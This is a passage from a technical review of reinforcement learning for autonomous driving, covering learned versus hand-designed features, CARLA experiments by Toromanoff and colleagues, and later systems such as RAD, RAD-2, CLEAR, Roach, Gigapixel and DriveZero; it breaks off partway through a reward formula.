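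Condensed inputs reduce N. In *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving*, for example, the agents with explicit affordances learned to navigate much sooner than one that relied on learned features for obstacles. If the inputs come from the simulator's state, the simulator also doesn't have to render camera views, and the network can be small. Think2Drive trained in three days on one graphics card, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to its low-dimensional state.

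The simulator that Xiong and colleagues used, which produces no images, ran about 3 million steps per second on 16 data-centre processors. At that rate, 20 million steps take about seven seconds. Toromanoff and colleagues needed more than a week to run that many in CARLA with a consumer graphics card. The hardware is very different, and the 3 million figure counts every car in the simulation, but the gap helps explain why researchers prefer to do the trial and error without cameras. Commercial games can be slower still. Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so Lee and colleagues collected experience on 20 PlayStation consoles at once.

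Faster graphics only partly speed up training from images. Rowe and colleagues built a simulator that renders simple camera views at 50,000 steps per second, and found that running and updating a large driving network then became the slowest part. *DriveZero* (2026) restricts reinforcement learning to a policy that receives structured state, citing the combination of many training steps and images that take a lot of computation.

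### Implicit affordances in the CARLA Challenge

Toromanoff and colleagues faced all four difficulties when they entered the CARLA Challenge, a competition in which agents had to drive in towns they had never seen, with both European and American traffic lights. They dealt with these difficulties by training the encoder on labels and using reinforcement learning only for the layers after it. They won the camera-only track with a single front camera.

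CARLA's autopilot first drove around and recorded about a million frames with labels from the simulator. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a standard network for recognising images, with about 140 times as many convolutional weights as the network then typical in Atari research. It took four successive frames and learned to predict:

- a segmented image with six categories, including road, road markings and moving obstacles
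- whether there was a traffic light, its state and its distance
- whether the car was at a junction
- the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the road

The autopilot always kept to the middle of its lane, so the researchers also recorded with the camera shifted. Without these views, the encoder worked poorly whenever the learning agent strayed from the centre.

They then froze the encoder's weights and discarded its predictions. The policy received the 8,192 internal features from which the encoder had made those predictions, along with the car's recent speeds and steering angles. Toromanoff and colleagues called these features *implicit affordances*. Storing features instead of images cut memory use about twentyfold. The policy could also use any information in the features, including the positions of obstacles in the segmented image, without the designers having to reduce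 it to a short list.

The reward was dense. At every step, the agent earned up to 1 point for driving at a desired speed. The desired speed fell towards zero as the car approached a red light or an obstacle. The agent lost points for being off centre or at an angle to the lane. The drive ended with a penalty of 1 if the car collided with something, ran a red light, strayed more than 2 metres from the lane centre or stopped for no reason.

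### Labels, random features and learning from scratch

Toromanoff and colleagues tested what the labels contributed by training agents with different encoders in Town 5, a large American-style town with multi-lane roads. Each test route had ten junctions, and the main measure was the percentage of these that the agent crossed. Only leaving the road ended a test drive, so the researchers counted red-light violations and collisions separately.

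| Encoder | Junctions crossed after 10 million steps | After 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward from scratch | under 10% | stopped early |
| Random weights, frozen | not reported | 0% |
| Trained without traffic-light labels | 17.9% | 27% |
| Trained without segmentation labels | 27.7% | 41.6% |
| Trained on all labels | 24.9% | 61.9% |

The first row covers three networks: the small Atari network, a version of it for larger images, and the full ResNet-18. All three averaged less than one junction crossed per route. The researchers stopped these runs at 10 million steps because they were slow and unsuccessful. Training the full ResNet-18 from scratch took three times as long as training with implicit affordances, even counting the time spent on the labels.

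The from-scratch networks stopped training at 10 million steps, so the fair comparison is with the fully labelled encoder at the same point. The encoder had then reached 24.9 per cent, averaged over six runs that varied widely, while the from-scratch networks were below 10 per cent. The encoder's 61.9 per cent came after another 10 million steps. The from-scratch networks might also have improved with that extra training, though nothing in their first 10 million steps suggests it.

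The frozen random encoder had most of the practical advantages of the one trained on labels. Its features took up just as little memory, and reinforcement learning had to train only the later layers. The agent still crossed no junctions, so making the learning problem smaller was not enough. The features also had to represent the road in a usable way.

Each kind of label helped with the part of driving it described. The agent trained without traffic-light labels passed 80 per cent of lights correctly, compared with 97.6 per cent for the agent with all labels. An agent that ignored the lights would have passed about 25 per cent correctly, so the features still held some information about their colour, perhaps because the segmentation labels marked where the lights were. Without segmentation labels, the agent avoided 63 per cent of pedestrians, compared with 76 per cent with all labels. When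 the encoder received one frame at a time instead of four, the agent crossed 29.6 per cent of junctions, less than half the usual result, although the researchers ran this test only once.

An agent with good features still drove badly when its reward was poor. In another experiment, Toromanoff and colleagues kept the encoder trained on labels but held the desired speed constant, so the agent could learn to brake only from the penalties that ended its drives. It committed a violation at 69 per cent of the traffic lights it passed, close to the 75 per cent expected of an agent that ignores them, and hit 58 per cent of the pedestrians who crossed its path. The successful agents had received information about lights and obstacles during training through both the encoder's labels and the desired speed in the reward.

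### New towns, new weather and the encoder's training data

Toromanoff and colleagues also tested two policies in towns where neither had trained. The percentages are again junctions crossed.

| Policy trained in | New European town | New American town |
|---|---|---|
| One American town | 2.4% | 42.6% |
| One European and two American towns | 58.4% | 36.2% |

The encoder had already trained on European traffic lights, so a failure to recognise them is unlikely to explain the 2.4 per cent. Its labelled frames came mainly from two towns, one American and one European, but the policy had trained only in the American one. The encoder's features form a 4 by 4 grid that corresponds roughly to regions of the image, so European lights, which appear in a different region from American ones, affect different features. The policy had not learned to stop at European lights because it had never been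 rewarded or penalised for its response to those features. An explicit affordance would have removed this difference, since a red light 15 metres ahead produces the same values in either town.

Training the encoder on varied data was therefore not enough; the policy also had to practice in varied towns. The second policy also trained for 50 million steps instead of 20 million, so the extra towns may not account for all of its improvement in the European town. In the American town its result was six points lower, but a difference that small means little without repeated runs.

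The opposite problem, an encoder trained without the right data, appeared in new weather. For a later test on the NoCrash benchmark, the researchers retrained the whole system under the benchmark's rules, with labelled frames only from Town 1 in the four training weathers. In new weather, the agent completed 36 per cent of drives on the empty streets of Town 1, where it had trained, while an imitation-learning system completed 87 per cent. The encoder had classified sunlight reflecting off the road as a moving obstacle, so the policy braked and never set off again. On the older CARLA benchmark, whose test weathers were closer to the training ones, the same approach completed every drive.

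More reinforcement learning in bright sun would not have taught the encoder to recognise glare, because its weights were frozen and the reward could not change them. The policy might have learned to discount the false obstacles, at the risk of also ignoring real ones. Correcting the encoder would have required labelled frames from the new weather.

### Encoders trained by reward since 2024

Racing provides the best evidence that reward can train an image encoder. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that beat the best human drivers in time trials, where each car drives alone. Lee and colleagues extended the approach to races against 19 computer-controlled cars, using an encoder with three convolutional layers that learned without labels or pretraining. Starting from last place,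 their agent won by larger margins than a former world champion on two circuits and did better than in most of the champion's races on a third, though it made more contact with other cars.

The agent still depended on condensed inputs during training. Lee and colleagues used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return that will follow. The actor received images and on-board measurements such as speed. Instead of images, the critic received 177 points along the track's edges and the exact position, velocity and acceleration of up to 14 nearby cars. Training adjusted the encoder so that the actor would choose actions with higher estimated returns. The critic's estimates were more accurate because it did not have to learn to interpret images.

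When the critic received only the actor's inputs, the agent did not win most races. This comparison ran for only a quarter of the main agent's training, so, like the from-scratch runs in CARLA, it may understate what longer training could achieve. The races also had no traffic lights or pedestrians, and each agent drove one car on one circuit in fixed weather.

Some of the trouble with larger encoders comes from how researchers connect them to the policy. Sokar and Castro found that enlarging only the connection between the encoder and the next layer hurt Atari agents about as much as enlarging the whole network. An encoder's output is a grid of height H and width W with C features in each cell, so connecting it to n units takes H × W × C × n weights. Averaging each feature over the grid reduces this to C × n. With that change, larger networks performed better instead of worse. The ResNet-18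 that failed when trained from scratch in CARLA didn't average its features, so its connection had 4 × 4 × 512 × 1,024 weights, or about 8.4 million. Averaging would have left about half a million. Its design, rather than the weak reward, may therefore explain part of its failure. However, Atari games are visually much simpler than streets, and averaging can discard information about where a light or pedestrian is.

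The driving systems of 2026 still don't train large camera encoders by reward alone. *DriveZero* starts from an encoder trained to reproduce the features of existing vision models, and Xiong and colleagues use a frozen vision model with small trainable layers on top. Han and colleagues train their encoder to reconstruct images and predict rewards, then freeze it before the policy starts to learn. Predicting rewards can help the encoder keep details, such as the colour of a light, that reconstruction alone might lose.

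The finding from 2019 therefore still holds for encoders of the size used in city driving, although small ones can learn from reward when a critic has access to the true state. The main obstacle seems to be the amount of training needed, since the reward-trained network in Rowe and colleagues' comparison eventually reached the same score as the one with a teacher. They describe reinforcement learning directly from pixels as an open challenge worth pursuing, because a teacher that works from simulator state may react to a car that is hidden from the student's cameras.

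## The case for learning features from raw sensors

Researchers who favour raw sensors accept that reward trains an encoder slowly, but they expect the result to cope better with roads and objects that nobody planned for. Their argument has four premises:

- No designer can list everything that will matter on the road.
- Features trained on the driving objective keep what driving needs.
- Learned features have already overtaken hand-made ones in image recognition.
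- Performance keeps growing with more data and compute.

Rietsch and colleagues relied on the third premise when they suggested that learning features from reward might help with generalisation. The first two premises come mostly from engineers who trained networks to copy human drivers, and both are weaker when the training signal is a reward.

### Listing what matters

NVIDIA's PilotNet is a network that turns images of the road ahead into steering angles. Bojarski, Firner and Jackel (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, argue that because it is trained on human steering, engineers don't have to anticipate what is important in an image. They mapped which parts of each image most influenced the steering. These included lane markings, road edges and other cars, but also roadside bushes and unusual types of vehicle, which they thought engineers would have struggled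 to foresee.

The bushes are weaker evidence against affordances than they seem, because a network trained to estimate the distance to the road edge could also learn to use them as a visual cue. Sauer and colleagues' affordance network used a pedestrian's shadow as a cue, although nobody had labelled shadows. The designer of an affordance list has to choose which quantities the network estimates, but the network can learn which cues to use. Stronger evidence would be a situation that no quantity on the list covers, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

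Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, applies the premise to value judgements. In a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he wrote that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he illustrated these judgements with examples from real roads. How much room to leave a cyclist, for instance, depends on the oncoming traffic, the speed and the width of the lane.

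A network that copies people can pick up such judgements from their driving. In reinforcement learning, someone has to write them into the reward. The 2017 CARLA agent of Dosovitskiy and colleagues received this reward at each step:

reward = 1000 × (progress towards the goal, in km)
+ 0.05 × (change in speed, in km/h)
− 0.00002 × (new collision damage)
− 2 × (change in overlap with the pavement)
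− 2 × (change in overlap with the oncoming lane)

This list is also hand-made, and its last two penalties apply only to changes, so a car that has moved fully into the oncoming lane gets no further penalty for staying there. That may help explain why, in traffic in its training town, the agent committed an oncoming-lane violation every 0.18 km, compared with every 33 km for the imitation network. An agent with a camera receives far more information than an affordance agent, but the reward trains its encoder to keep only what affects the terms the designer chose.

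### Training features on the driving objective

A conventional driving system trains its components on intermediate goals, such as detecting lanes. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), NVIDIA's earlier paper on learned steering, argues that people choose these goals because they are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. In an *end-to-end* system, training adjusts the layers between sensors and output together to reduce the error in the final driving action. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the same weakness in conventional systems. A detector's score may have little to do with planning, because missing a parked car in a side street can lower the score as much as missing a car that is pulling out ahead.

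Training on the driving objective can also remove useful features. *FROST-Drive* (2026) took the vision encoder from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and compared keeping it frozen with training it further on driving. The frozen version did significantly better on a Waymo dataset of rare situations. Further training may have overwritten general knowledge that ordinary driving seldom requires. Neither version learned by trial and error, but the result contradicts the premise that training on driving produces the features an agent needs, and does so in the situations where generalisation matters most. It doesn't favour affordances either, since the frozen features came from broad training and not from a designer's list.

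The driving objective can only preserve features that make a difference during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that braking or swerving for a pedestrian was rare in their training, and that end-to-end systems are vulnerable to rare events.

### The comparison with image recognition

Until about 2012, most image-recognition systems used features that people had designed, such as counts of edges at different angles. That year a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and learned features soon replaced designed ones.

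The ImageNet network learned its own features from pixels instead of relying on hand-designed ones, but people still chose the 1,000 categories and labelled the photographs. A network that predicts affordances also learns its own features from pixels, while people choose which affordances it predicts. The ImageNet result therefore supports predicted affordances at least as well as it supports an agent that has no predefined list of them.

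The analogy is weaker still when the training signal is a reward, which may depend on something the camera recorded many steps earlier. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, call this the problem of credit allocation. They also point out that their reward, based on how far the car drove before a safety driver took over, becomes less informative as the agent improves. Ten corrections take one kilometre of driving if the safety driver takes over every 100 metres, but 10,000 km if takeovers are 1,000 km apart. By contrast, a labelled image collection provides an answer for every image, however good the network becomes.

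Atari games are a closer precedent, because networks have learned from reward to play them using screen images. These agents usually play the same game they trained on, so their success shows that reward can train an encoder, but not how well its features would work in a new environment.

### Two early agents trained from pixels

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' agent learned its features from reward alone. It received the two latest camera images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, along with its speed, its distance to the goal, its collision damage and the route planner's current command. On the hardest task, reaching a destination through traffic, it succeeded in 7 per cent of attempts in the training town and 2 per cent in the new town, after practising for the equivalent of 12 days. The imitation network, trained on 14 hours of driving, succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts in the training town and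 38 per cent in the new town.

The comparison was not a fair test of learned features. The simulator was too slow for the researchers to tune the agent's settings extensively. They also trained the agent without two techniques for improving generalisation that the imitation network used: random changes to the images, such as blur and brightness, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. To check the algorithm, they trained a copy of the agent to navigate a three-dimensional maze. It did well after the same 10 million steps, so the algorithm worked and driving was the harder problem.

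In 2018, Kendall and colleagues, from the British company Wayve, trained an agent in a real car, a two-seat Renault Twizy with one camera. The agent had to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road at no more than 10 km/h. Each attempt ended when the safety driver took over. After 35 attempts and 37 minutes, the agent drove the road with one takeover. Driving straight at a constant speed led to 11 takeovers, so the task required steering.

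A second version first compressed each image with an autoencoder trained without reward, and needed only 11 attempts and 15 minutes to drive the road without a takeover. In the researchers' simulator, where the images were simpler, the autoencoder had made little difference. The researchers doubted that compression alone would be enough for harder driving, because the reward would be needed to determine which parts of an image matter. They reported the best result for each version. The car trained and tested on the same road, so the experiment provides no evidence about unfamiliar roads.

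### Current systems start with a trained encoder

Recent systems no longer rely on reward to train perception from scratch. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, and *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used CARLA and a much larger pretrained model. These systems differ from the early agents mainly in how much of the network reinforcement learning changes.

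| System | First training of the camera encoder | What reinforcement learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA baseline | none | the whole network |
| Learning to Drive in a Day, pixel version | none | the whole network |
| RAD | labels and human driving | one of two camera encoders, and the planner |
| RAD-2 | labels | the networks that propose and score paths |
| CLEAR | general images and text, then expert driving | a small network that corrects the planned path |

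### RAD: practice in reconstructed streets

RAD takes a sequence of images from several cameras, which one encoder converts into a bird's-eye view. One smaller network extracts lanes, road boundaries and traffic signals from this view, and another extracts the positions, speeds and likely paths of other road users. A separate image encoder supplies visual detail that these descriptions might omit. The planner combines all of this with the route and the car's own motion. It then chooses how far to move sideways and forwards over the next half-second, with 61 options for each.

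Gao and colleagues first trained the bird's-eye encoder and its two networks on labels from 2,000 hours of human driving, then froze them. Next, they trained the image encoder and planner to imitate the human drivers. For reinforcement learning, they selected 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic and reconstructed each one with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. It can render the scene from positions the camera never occupied, so the agent still receives plausible images when it leaves the recorded path. The agent trained in 3,968 of these scenes, with one imitation step for every four reinforcement learning steps.

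The reward consists of penalties for hitting a moving object, hitting a stationary one, straying more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, and pointing more than 40 degrees away from it. Each of these events also ends the drive. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything or leaving the path is not penalised, so the agent has to learn about traffic lights mainly from imitation.

Because such penalties are rare, the researchers added guidance about how to respond to them. If the car hits something ahead, an extra training term makes braking more likely, and if it hits something on the left, another term makes steering right more likely. The table shows how often the car collided in the 337 remaining scenes, according to which last stage of training was used.

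| Last stage of training | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% |
| Both | 8.9% |
| Both, without the extra guidance | 24.9% |

Combining reward and imitation worked much better than either alone, but only when hand-written rules guided the agent on which way to steer and when to brake. Without those rules, the agent collided slightly more often than one trained by imitation alone.

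The 337 test scenes were not used for reinforcement learning, but they came from the same 2,000 hours of driving that supplied the labels and demonstrations for the earlier training stages. Gao and colleagues do not describe removing them from that earlier training data. The other road users in the test scenes replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the agent.

Of the three recent systems, only RAD uses reinforcement learning to change a camera encoder. Gao and colleagues did not test freezing that encoder during the last training stage, so the improvement could come from better features, from a planner that makes better use of the existing ones, or from both.

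### RAD-2: reward applied to bird's-eye features

RAD-2 uses the same kind of perception network as RAD, trained on labels. A generator, which learned from about 50,000 hours of human driving, proposes 32 paths for the next few seconds. A second network, the discriminator, scores the paths, and the car follows the best-scoring one.

Rendering camera images is slow, so most of the reinforcement learning runs without it. The simulator takes the bird's-eye features of a recorded scene and shifts and rotates them to match the simulated car's position. If the simulated car is a metre to the left of the recording car's position, the features move a metre to the right. This training updates the generator and discriminator, but not the encoder that produced the features.

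The safety reward for a drive depends on its most dangerous moment:

reward = minimum over all steps of (T − T_max)

where T is the time until a collision if the car continues as planned, and T_max is the longest time considered. If T_max is 3 seconds and the car's closest call was 1 second from a collision, the reward is −2. A second reward encourages the car to cover slightly more distance than the human driver did.

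To train the discriminator, the researchers compare four drives that start from the same situation. They subtract the average reward from each drive's reward and divide by the standard deviation. Rewards of −2, −1, −1 and 0 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the discriminator learns to give higher scores to the paths chosen in the drive with a reward of 0 and lower scores to those chosen in the drive with a reward of −2.

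The generator learns from corrected examples. When a drive along one of its paths heads towards a collision, a fixed, hand-written rule slows the car along the same route, and the generator trains to reproduce the slower version.

RAD-2 collided in 23.4 per cent of 512 risky clips held out from reinforcement learning, compared with 53.3 per cent for a similar planner trained only by imitation. Gao and colleagues also trained and tested the discriminator in reconstructed scenes with rendered images. There, RAD-2 collided in 25.0 per cent of 256 held-out scenes and the original RAD in 28.1 per cent, a difference of eight scenes. As with RAD, they do not say whether the test clips were also left out of the earlier training.

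Pretraining helped even in the part of the network trained with reward. When the researchers trained only the discriminator, collisions occurred in 33.7 per cent of clips if it started with weights from the imitation-trained planner, compared with 42.6 per cent if parts of it started without them.

### CLEAR: correcting a pretrained driver

CLEAR, from July 2026, receives an image from a front camera, the car's speed, route information and a text prompt. It is built on InternVL3-1B, a general vision-language model. Shi and colleagues first trained this model to predict a path and a speed by imitating expert driving in CARLA, using about 3.1 million recorded frames.

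During reinforcement learning, the vision encoder and the language model stay frozen while a small policy learns to correct the predicted plan. The policy outputs five numbers: a sideways shift at each of four points ahead of the car, and a change in speed. If the plan puts one point 0.5 metres to the left of the car's current line and the policy shifts it 0.3 metres to the right, the car aims for 0.2 metres to the left. The reward is based on progress along the route and is reduced for minor violations. A collision or a red-light violation brings a further penalty and ends the drive.

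The agent collected 100 million steps of experience in 64 copies of CARLA running at once, which took about six days. The researchers then tested it on 36 routes, each 1 to 2 km long, in Towns 1 to 6. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on none of the routes and covered 21 per cent of the distance on average. Afterwards, it succeeded on nine and covered 47 per cent.

The improvement was much smaller on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes that average 150 metres. A version of CLEAR built on the older InternVL2-1B succeeded on 68.2 per cent of them, compared with 67.3 per cent for SimLingo, an imitation system with the same base model, a difference of two routes. Raw2Drive, which uses simulator state during training, succeeded on 50.2 per cent. CLEAR was better than SimLingo at giving way but worse at obeying traffic signs, scoring 67.9 per cent to SimLingo's 82.5. Small errors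 have more time to build up on long routes, which may be why learning from the consequences of its own driving helped CLEAR more there.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that the CARLA test towns were absent from training, so neither result shows generalisation to new roads. They did test CLEAR on nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, without further training. Its planned paths were on average 0.49 metres from the human driver's, closer than those of all the systems they compared it with, which had been trained on nuScenes. But this was not a closed-loop test. They also give no nuScenes result for the model before reinforcement learning, so the good result may come from the pretrained model rather than the reward.

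### Why reward rarely changes the encoder

Shi and colleagues froze their encoder because they had limited computing resources. RAD-2 is limited by its simulator, whose method of shifting features works only if they form a map-like grid. Gao and colleagues note that this method does not suit systems that plan directly from camera pixels.

A further difficulty arises when the encoder's features help determine the reward. In *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict future bird's-eye maps and calculated the reward from those maps. If reinforcement learning could change that network, the agent might earn more reward by making obstacles disappear from the predictions. Wu and colleagues therefore froze everything except the part that adjusts the car's path, and warn that training would otherwise collapse.

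These designs learn most of their features through other training methods and use reward to train the agent to act on them, much as Toromanoff and colleagues did with implicit affordances in 2019. Guan and colleagues accordingly see reinforcement learning as a complement to imitation, useful for learning to recover from the agent's own mistakes. They also point out that many systems called end-to-end still contain lane maps, object lists and other structured descriptions, and their own definition of the term includes DeepDriving, which uses 13 affordances. An end-to-end system's success is therefore not necessarily evidence for learning features from reward. Lee and colleagues' racing agent is better evidence because its encoder learned entirely from reward, but it raced only on circuits where it had trained.

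### More data and compute

CLEAR provides some support for the premise about scale. Its driving score on the long routes was 18.4 before reinforcement learning, 12.7 with 10 million steps of it, 25.3 with 40 million, and 39.9 with 100 million. The largest run also used 16 times as much experience in each update as the smallest, so the extra steps may not explain the whole improvement. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the additional training improved the agent's decisions, not its features. A policy that receives affordances might benefit in the same way.

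Xu and colleagues warn that adding large amounts of ordinary driving data brings rapidly diminishing returns, and propose choosing scenes by danger, rarity and the model's uncertainty. RAD-2's results support this kind of selection. When Gao and colleagues removed clips in which every drive had a similar outcome, the share of drives that covered the full distance rose from 66.2 to 72.8 per cent, with almost no change in collisions. But selecting scenes also requires someone to decide what is important, and learned features were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

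Companies with extensive driving data disagree about how much to rely on learning directly from raw sensors. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that go directly from raw sensor data to steering commands. Waymo, whose cars have driven 200 million miles autonomously, has replaced many of its specialised models with fewer, larger ones. It has also tried the direct approach but decided not to rely on it alone because of safety concerns.

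## Training on simulator state, driving from sensors

Large camera encoders are hard to train with reward, so some researchers use reward only to train a policy on the simulator's true state, where reinforcement learning takes little compute. They then train a second network to reproduce that policy's behaviour from sensor data. This is a form of *distillation*, in which the first policy is a *privileged teacher* and the second network is its student. The teacher can use information that no car could collect, because only the student has to work in a car.

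### Learning by Cheating

*Learning by Cheating* (Dian Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) made the approach well known in driving research. Its teacher "cheated" by receiving a top-down map from CARLA, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and each colour of traffic light. The teacher learned by copying about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot in Town 1, rather than from reward. The student received one forward camera image, the car's speed and a turn command. Both networks output a few points for the car to drive through, and a conventional controller followed them.

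In tests by Dian Chen and colleagues, copying in two stages instead of one did not by itself improve driving. They argue that it helps because a network trained directly on images has to learn to see and to act at the same time, while two stages let it learn these skills one after the other. The table gives the percentage of drives completed on the original CARLA benchmark, on routes with several turns in a new town and new weather.

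| How the camera network trained | Drives completed |
|---|---|
| Directly from the autopilot | 20% |
| From the teacher, on recorded drives | 16% |
| From the teacher, on the student's own drives | 64% |
| From the teacher, on recorded drives, for every turn command | 96% |
| From the teacher, on the student's own drives, for every turn command | 100% |

The gains came because a teacher can provide more than a recording. If the autopilot turned left at a junction, the recording contains only the left turn. The teacher can also output a path for turning right or going straight, so one image provides several examples. The 20 per cent in the first row probably understates how well direct imitation can perform, because earlier systems added steering disturbances to their training drives and this one did not.

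Dian Chen and colleagues also tested a system in which one network estimated the map from the camera image and a policy drove from the estimate, much as an affordance system drives from predicted affordances. This system completed 32 per cent of drives, or 62 per cent after the researchers added disturbed drives to its training data. The estimated maps were good on recorded frames but went wrong when the car was in a slightly unfamiliar position. In this experiment, copying the teacher's behaviour worked better than estimating its map. Even the student that trained only on recorded drives completed 96 per cent, so practice on the student's own drives can't explain the whole difference.

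### Distillation on the student's own drives

A student that trains only on its teacher's drives has few examples of a car out of position, so its steering errors tend to grow. *Dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, addresses this by letting the student drive during training. The teacher computes what it would do in each state the student reaches, and the student trains to match it. Rowe and colleagues write the objective in this form:

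minimise the average of L( π_student(O_student(S)), π_teacher(O_teacher(S)) ) over states S from the student's own drives

S is the full state of the simulator. O_student(S) is the part the student receives, such as a camera image, and O_teacher(S) is the teacher's map or list. Each policy π produces an action or a path, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. If the student drifts half a metre to the right, the teacher outputs a correction to the left, and the student learns to associate the off-centre image with that correction. Ordinary imitation uses the same formula but takes S from the teacher's drives.

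People are poorly suited to this kind of teaching because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a person can drive a car well but finds it hard to say what steering angle someone else should have used in each frame. A trained policy can compute that angle for every frame.

### Roach: a teacher trained by reward

A teacher that copies an autopilot cannot learn to drive better than the autopilot. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train their teacher, Roach, on bird's-eye images. Training took 10 million steps, which ran for between four days and a week on one machine.

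Even with these condensed inputs, an agent trained on reward with a standard exploration method learned to stand still, which avoided penalties. Zhang and colleagues added a training term that applies to the last 100 steps, or ten seconds, before a drive fails. It makes slower driving more likely over those steps if the drive ended in a collision or a red-light violation, and acceleration more likely if the car got stuck.

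Roach is a neural network, so a student can learn from more than its chosen action. Roach also outputs a probability distribution over actions, which shows how much better one action is than another, and computes 256 internal features from which it derives the action. The student can train to produce the same features from a camera image, by minimising

‖ features of teacher − features of student ‖²

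Rain does not change a bird's-eye image drawn from the simulator's state or the features the teacher computes from it, so the student has to produce the same features in rain as in sunshine. The table shows how several students performed in busy traffic, in a new town and new weather.

| What the student copied | Drives completed |
|---|---|
| The autopilot's actions | 31% |
| Roach's actions | 57% |
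| Roach's action distributions | 74% |
| Roach's action distributions and features | 87% |

Roach itself completed 95 per cent of these drives and the autopilot 91 per cent, but the autopilot was a much worse teacher. This was partly because a rendering fault in CARLA gave puddles reflections that made the autopilot's student stop. Roach's students were less sensitive to these reflections.

In dense traffic, the best student completed 86 per cent of drives in familiar conditions and 78 per cent in the new town, whether the weather was familiar or new. That gap is small for a system with one camera. Roach had trained in that town, but the student had not collected data there.

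### Gigapixel: from boxes to photographs

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023), a review, criticised this kind of distillation as inefficient, partly because the student has to learn planning from scratch using noisy and redundant sensor inputs. Rowe and colleagues reduce this difficulty in Gigapixel (June 2026) by having the student learn to plan from very simple images before it receives any photographs.

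The teacher trains first. It is a small network of 2.7 million parameters that receives lists of nearby road users, road segments and traffic lights instead of images. It learns by *self-play*, a method from the earlier GIGAFLOW project in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars in a scene. The 335,000 starting scenes come from nuPlan, a collection of real driving recordings. Each car receives its own randomly chosen weights for the terms of the reward, such as the penalty for a collision or for harsh braking. The policy receives these weights as input, so it learns to drive cautiously or aggressively depending on their values. Training took 24 hours on eight data-centre processors.

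The student then learns from simplified camera views in which cars are plain boxes. The simulator draws about 50,000 of these views a second. Each car in a scene has its own copy of the student, so every car provides training examples. For each example, the simulator copies the current situation and lets the teacher drive from there for four seconds, and the student learns to output the teacher's path. Rowe and colleagues discard paths on which the teacher crashed or left the road, and give turns five times the weight of straight driving because they are rarer. At first the teacher chooses all the actions, and the student gradually takes over the driving over 125 million steps. This stage took 36 hours.

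The last stage adapts the student to real cameras. The researchers pair about 100,000 photographs with Gigapixel renderings of the same scenes. They freeze the planning part of the network and train only the perception part to produce nearly the same features and path from a photograph as from its rendering. If this works, the planner can respond to a real car as it learned to respond to the blue box that represents a car in the renderings.

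### Gigapixel's results on real scenes

HUGSIM is a closed-loop test in street scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Its score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average of safety and comfort. The test has four levels, and the surrounding cars drive more aggressively at each one. The scenes come from data sets not used in training. Rowe and colleagues compared their student with DrivoR, the same planner trained on human driving. One version of the planner proposes 64 paths and picks the one with the best predicted score, and a simpler version outputs a single path.

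| Planner and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 paths, human driving | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| 64 paths, Gigapixel | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |
| One path, human driving | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| One path, Gigapixel | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |

The single-path comparison is more informative. In the 64-path version, a separate network trained on real images, with scores similar to HUGSIM's own, chooses among the paths. This helps both planners and can hide weaknesses in the paths themselves. Without that help, the student taught in simulation leads by 12.5 points instead of 2.8.

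In the extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the planner trained on human driving scored 32.5, well above the 21.6 scored by Rowe and colleagues' student. After watching the drives, Rowe and colleagues concluded that the planner trained on human driving tended to drive fast and so escaped the hostile cars by accident, while their student gave way and got stuck. Getting stuck when others drive aggressively is also a failure to handle a new kind of traffic. The student's crashes were gentler, at an average of 7 km/h compared with 19 km/h, but these averages cover all four levels of the test, so we can't tell from them what caused its low score in the extreme scenes.

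In further tests, a version of the single-path planner that never experienced the consequences of its own actions in Gigapixel scored 18.6. Letting the student drive one car in each scene raised the score to 30.1, and letting it drive all of them raised it to 33.2. The adaptation to photographs mattered about as much. Without the requirement that the features match, the score fell from 33.2 to 18.5, and letting the planner change as well lowered it to 15.8.

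### DriveZero: separate training for seeing and acting

*DriveZero*, published in September 2026 by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, also combines a teacher trained by reinforcement learning with a student that uses cameras, but its student is never run in a simulator.

The encoder learns from four existing vision models trained on general images. One is good at spatial structure, one at the meaning of a whole image, one at object boundaries and one at depth. The encoder trains on web pictures and driving footage to reproduce the features of all four models from the same image, so nobody has to label cars or lanes. In a test with small encoders, the combined one scored 94.4 on the NAVSIM benchmark, a modest gain over 93.9 for the best single model.

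The teacher receives lists of up to 96 road users and 256 map elements, along with two points that it should drive towards. It learns from this reward at each step:

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

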